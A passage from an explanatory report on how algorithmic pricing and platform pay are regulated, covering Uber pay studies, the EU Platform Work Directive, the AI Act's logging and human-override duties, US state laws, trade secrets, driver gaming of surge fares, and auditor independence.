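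Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from that of other changes, such as in the number of drivers or passengers. Their sample is also small compared with the UK's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers, and drivers with complaints may have been more likely to join. A smaller American project, *FairFare* (2025), collected 76,625 rides from 45 drivers. Passengers paid $24.71 on average and drivers received $13.60 before tips, or 55%, but fees account for part of the difference. Because the figures combine rides from 2017 to 2024, they do not measure the effect of any change in Uber's pricing.

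### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, covers people who find work through apps and explicitly applies to software that affects their earnings. Article 9 requires platforms to disclose what kinds of decisions their systems make, the main factors they use, and the relative importance of each factor. Under Article 11, a worker can ask for an explanation and a review of a decision, and the platform has two weeks to give a reasoned reply. The directive also allows only a person to close a worker's account.

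Article 10 addresses some of the criticism of nominal oversight. Platforms must employ enough overseers with the competence, training and authority to override the software, and may not dismiss or discipline them for using that authority. Platforms must also work with workers' representatives to evaluate the effects of their systems at least every two years.

That evaluation matters more for pay than the right to have a single decision reviewed. A driver who receives 71% of one fare cannot tell from the explanation whether Uber systematically takes a larger share of expensive fares, because finding that out requires examining many drivers' trips together.

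EU states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the Directive. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) counted eight states, including Germany, that had not published a draft law.

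Some draft national laws go beyond the Directive's minimum requirements. Poland's draft, published in August, would let the labour inspectorate reclassify workers as employees, according to Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026). But a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute warned that the Czech government might use the Directive to weaken other labour protections, as Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) reports.

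The delay matters because a directive generally gives workers no claim against a private company until their state adopts it. A driver in Germany can rely on the GDPR today but not on Article 10. The European Commission can take late states to court. In 2025, such a case over a different directive led to a €34 million fine for Germany. Employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the law.

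### The AI Act's logs and overseers

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates systems by use and sets its strictest general duties for those it calls high-risk. These systems must log events automatically. Their suppliers must design them so that a person can understand their limits, ignore or override their output, and stop them. A company that uses one must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Both the supplier and the company using the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

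Six months is a short time to keep logs of many economic decisions. A customer who discovers two years into a loan that the lender's model used a wrong income figure may find the log no longer exists, unless other rules required the lender to keep it. The Act also does not require a log detailed enough for an auditor to rerun the calculation.

The duties for these uses were due to start in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

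Most prices will remain outside the high-risk rules even then.

| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Assessing a person's creditworthiness | Yes, except to detect fraud |
| Pricing life or health insurance for a person | Yes |
| Decisions affecting the terms of someone's work | Yes, which probably includes some pay systems |
| Pricing car or home insurance | Not listed |
| Shop prices, hotel rates and rents | Not listed |
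| An interest rate that is the same for every borrower | Not listed |

The list focuses on decisions about individuals, so duties that apply to a model scoring a single applicant may not apply to one that sets a single rate for thousands of borrowers. The Act's definition of AI also leaves out programs that only follow rules written by people, so LlamaRisk's formula for bond-like tokens would probably not count as AI.

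Besanson suggests building duties like these into the software as checks, each labelled with the legal provision it implements. An auditor could then trace a provision to its check, and the check to what happened in a particular case. In his simulation of a purchasing agent, the version with these checks never broke a hard limit as long as the checks were accurate. He concedes that a company could still misread the law and build a system that is "auditable against the wrong specification".

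### State laws in the United States

Several US states have passed laws on algorithmic pricing that require disclosure, ban a practice or protect the right to disagree.

Since November 2025, New York has required shops that use personal data to set an individual customer's price by algorithm to say so next to the price. They don't have to disclose which data they used or what other customers paid, and they need no notice for an algorithmic discount that is the same for everyone. A separate state law, in force since December 2025, bans rent software that coordinates landlords by combining their data. A landlord's right to reject the recommended rent is apparently no defence.

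California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, comes closest to protecting overrides. It covers algorithms that two or more companies use and that draw on competitors' data. It forbids using them as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing another company to adopt a price they recommend. This protects overrides less than the RealPage judgment, under which the software may not discourage a user from rejecting a rent. An awkward approval screen, for example, could violate the judgment but would probably not count as coercion under AB 325.

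Colorado has the clearest requirement to test algorithms, though it applies only to insurance. Under a 2021 law, insurers must examine whether their algorithms and outside data lead to unfair discrimination, and report to the state regulator. Colorado also requires ride-hailing companies to show drivers what the passenger paid, information that Uber stopped showing drivers in the UK.

| Law | Disclosure | Ban | Override or audit |
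|---|---|---|---|
| New York, personalised prices | Notice to the customer | None | None |
| New York, rents | None | Software that coordinates landlords | None |
| California, shared algorithms | None | Use in an agreement to restrain trade | No coercion to adopt a price |
| Colorado, insurance | Reports to the regulator | Unfair discrimination | Testing by the insurer |
| Colorado, ride-hailing | Fare and pay, to the driver | None | None for pay |

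None of these laws requires a company to let a person override its own pricing software or to have an outsider rerun its decisions.

### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies commonly resist disclosure by arguing that competitors would copy their model or that people would exploit it. The Amsterdam appeal court did not accept this as a reason to withhold information that drivers needed to understand decisions about them. Uber and Ola had also claimed that explaining fraud allegations would endanger their security, and the court rejected that too, according to Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees*. (Despite the title, the rulings concerned data rights.)

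In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. The company could explain the result by showing how different data would have changed it. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to give the disputed information to the court or the data protection authority, which would weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

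Gaming is a more serious concern for parameters than for individual decisions, because one person's trick can change the number for everyone. In 2019, drivers at Reagan National Airport near Washington told a local television station that they switched off their apps together shortly before flights landed. The software registered a shortage of cars and raised fares, and the drivers then logged back on. They did this without access to Uber's code, so keeping it secret gave limited protection.

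An operator can reduce the conflict by giving different people different information. A driver needs the fare, the pay and the personal data that affected them. An auditor needs the code, the settings and other people's trips, and can sign a confidentiality agreement. The public can receive totals, such as how Uber's share varies with the fare, without the thresholds that would help someone manipulate future prices.

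### Who audits the auditors

If a company shares its system's confidential details only with an auditor, everyone else must rely on that auditor's honesty. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can also replace one whose findings it dislikes.

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution inspections in Gujarat, India. Factories hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories and paid them from a central fund. Other inspectors rechecked some of their readings, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their emissions. The researchers introduced the changes together,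 so the result does not show how much each contributed.

Spot checks can deter false audit reports without an endless chain of auditors. If a false report earns the first auditor €20,000 in future business and a second auditor rechecks only one report in ten, a penalty above €200,000 makes lying unprofitable, provided the recheck catches every lie.

Some arrangements for pricing software already have one party choose the auditor and another pay. The government selects RealPage's monitor, and RealPage pays. Under the Platform Work Directive, workers' representatives can choose an expert to help them examine a platform's systems, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country has to cover reasonable costs. Aave has no such separation for its current risk manager, LlamaRisk.

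Publishing the evidence lets outsiders do some of this checking. Binns and colleagues released the code and data behind their study, so Uber, a drivers' union or another researcher can rerun the analysis and test the claims about pay.
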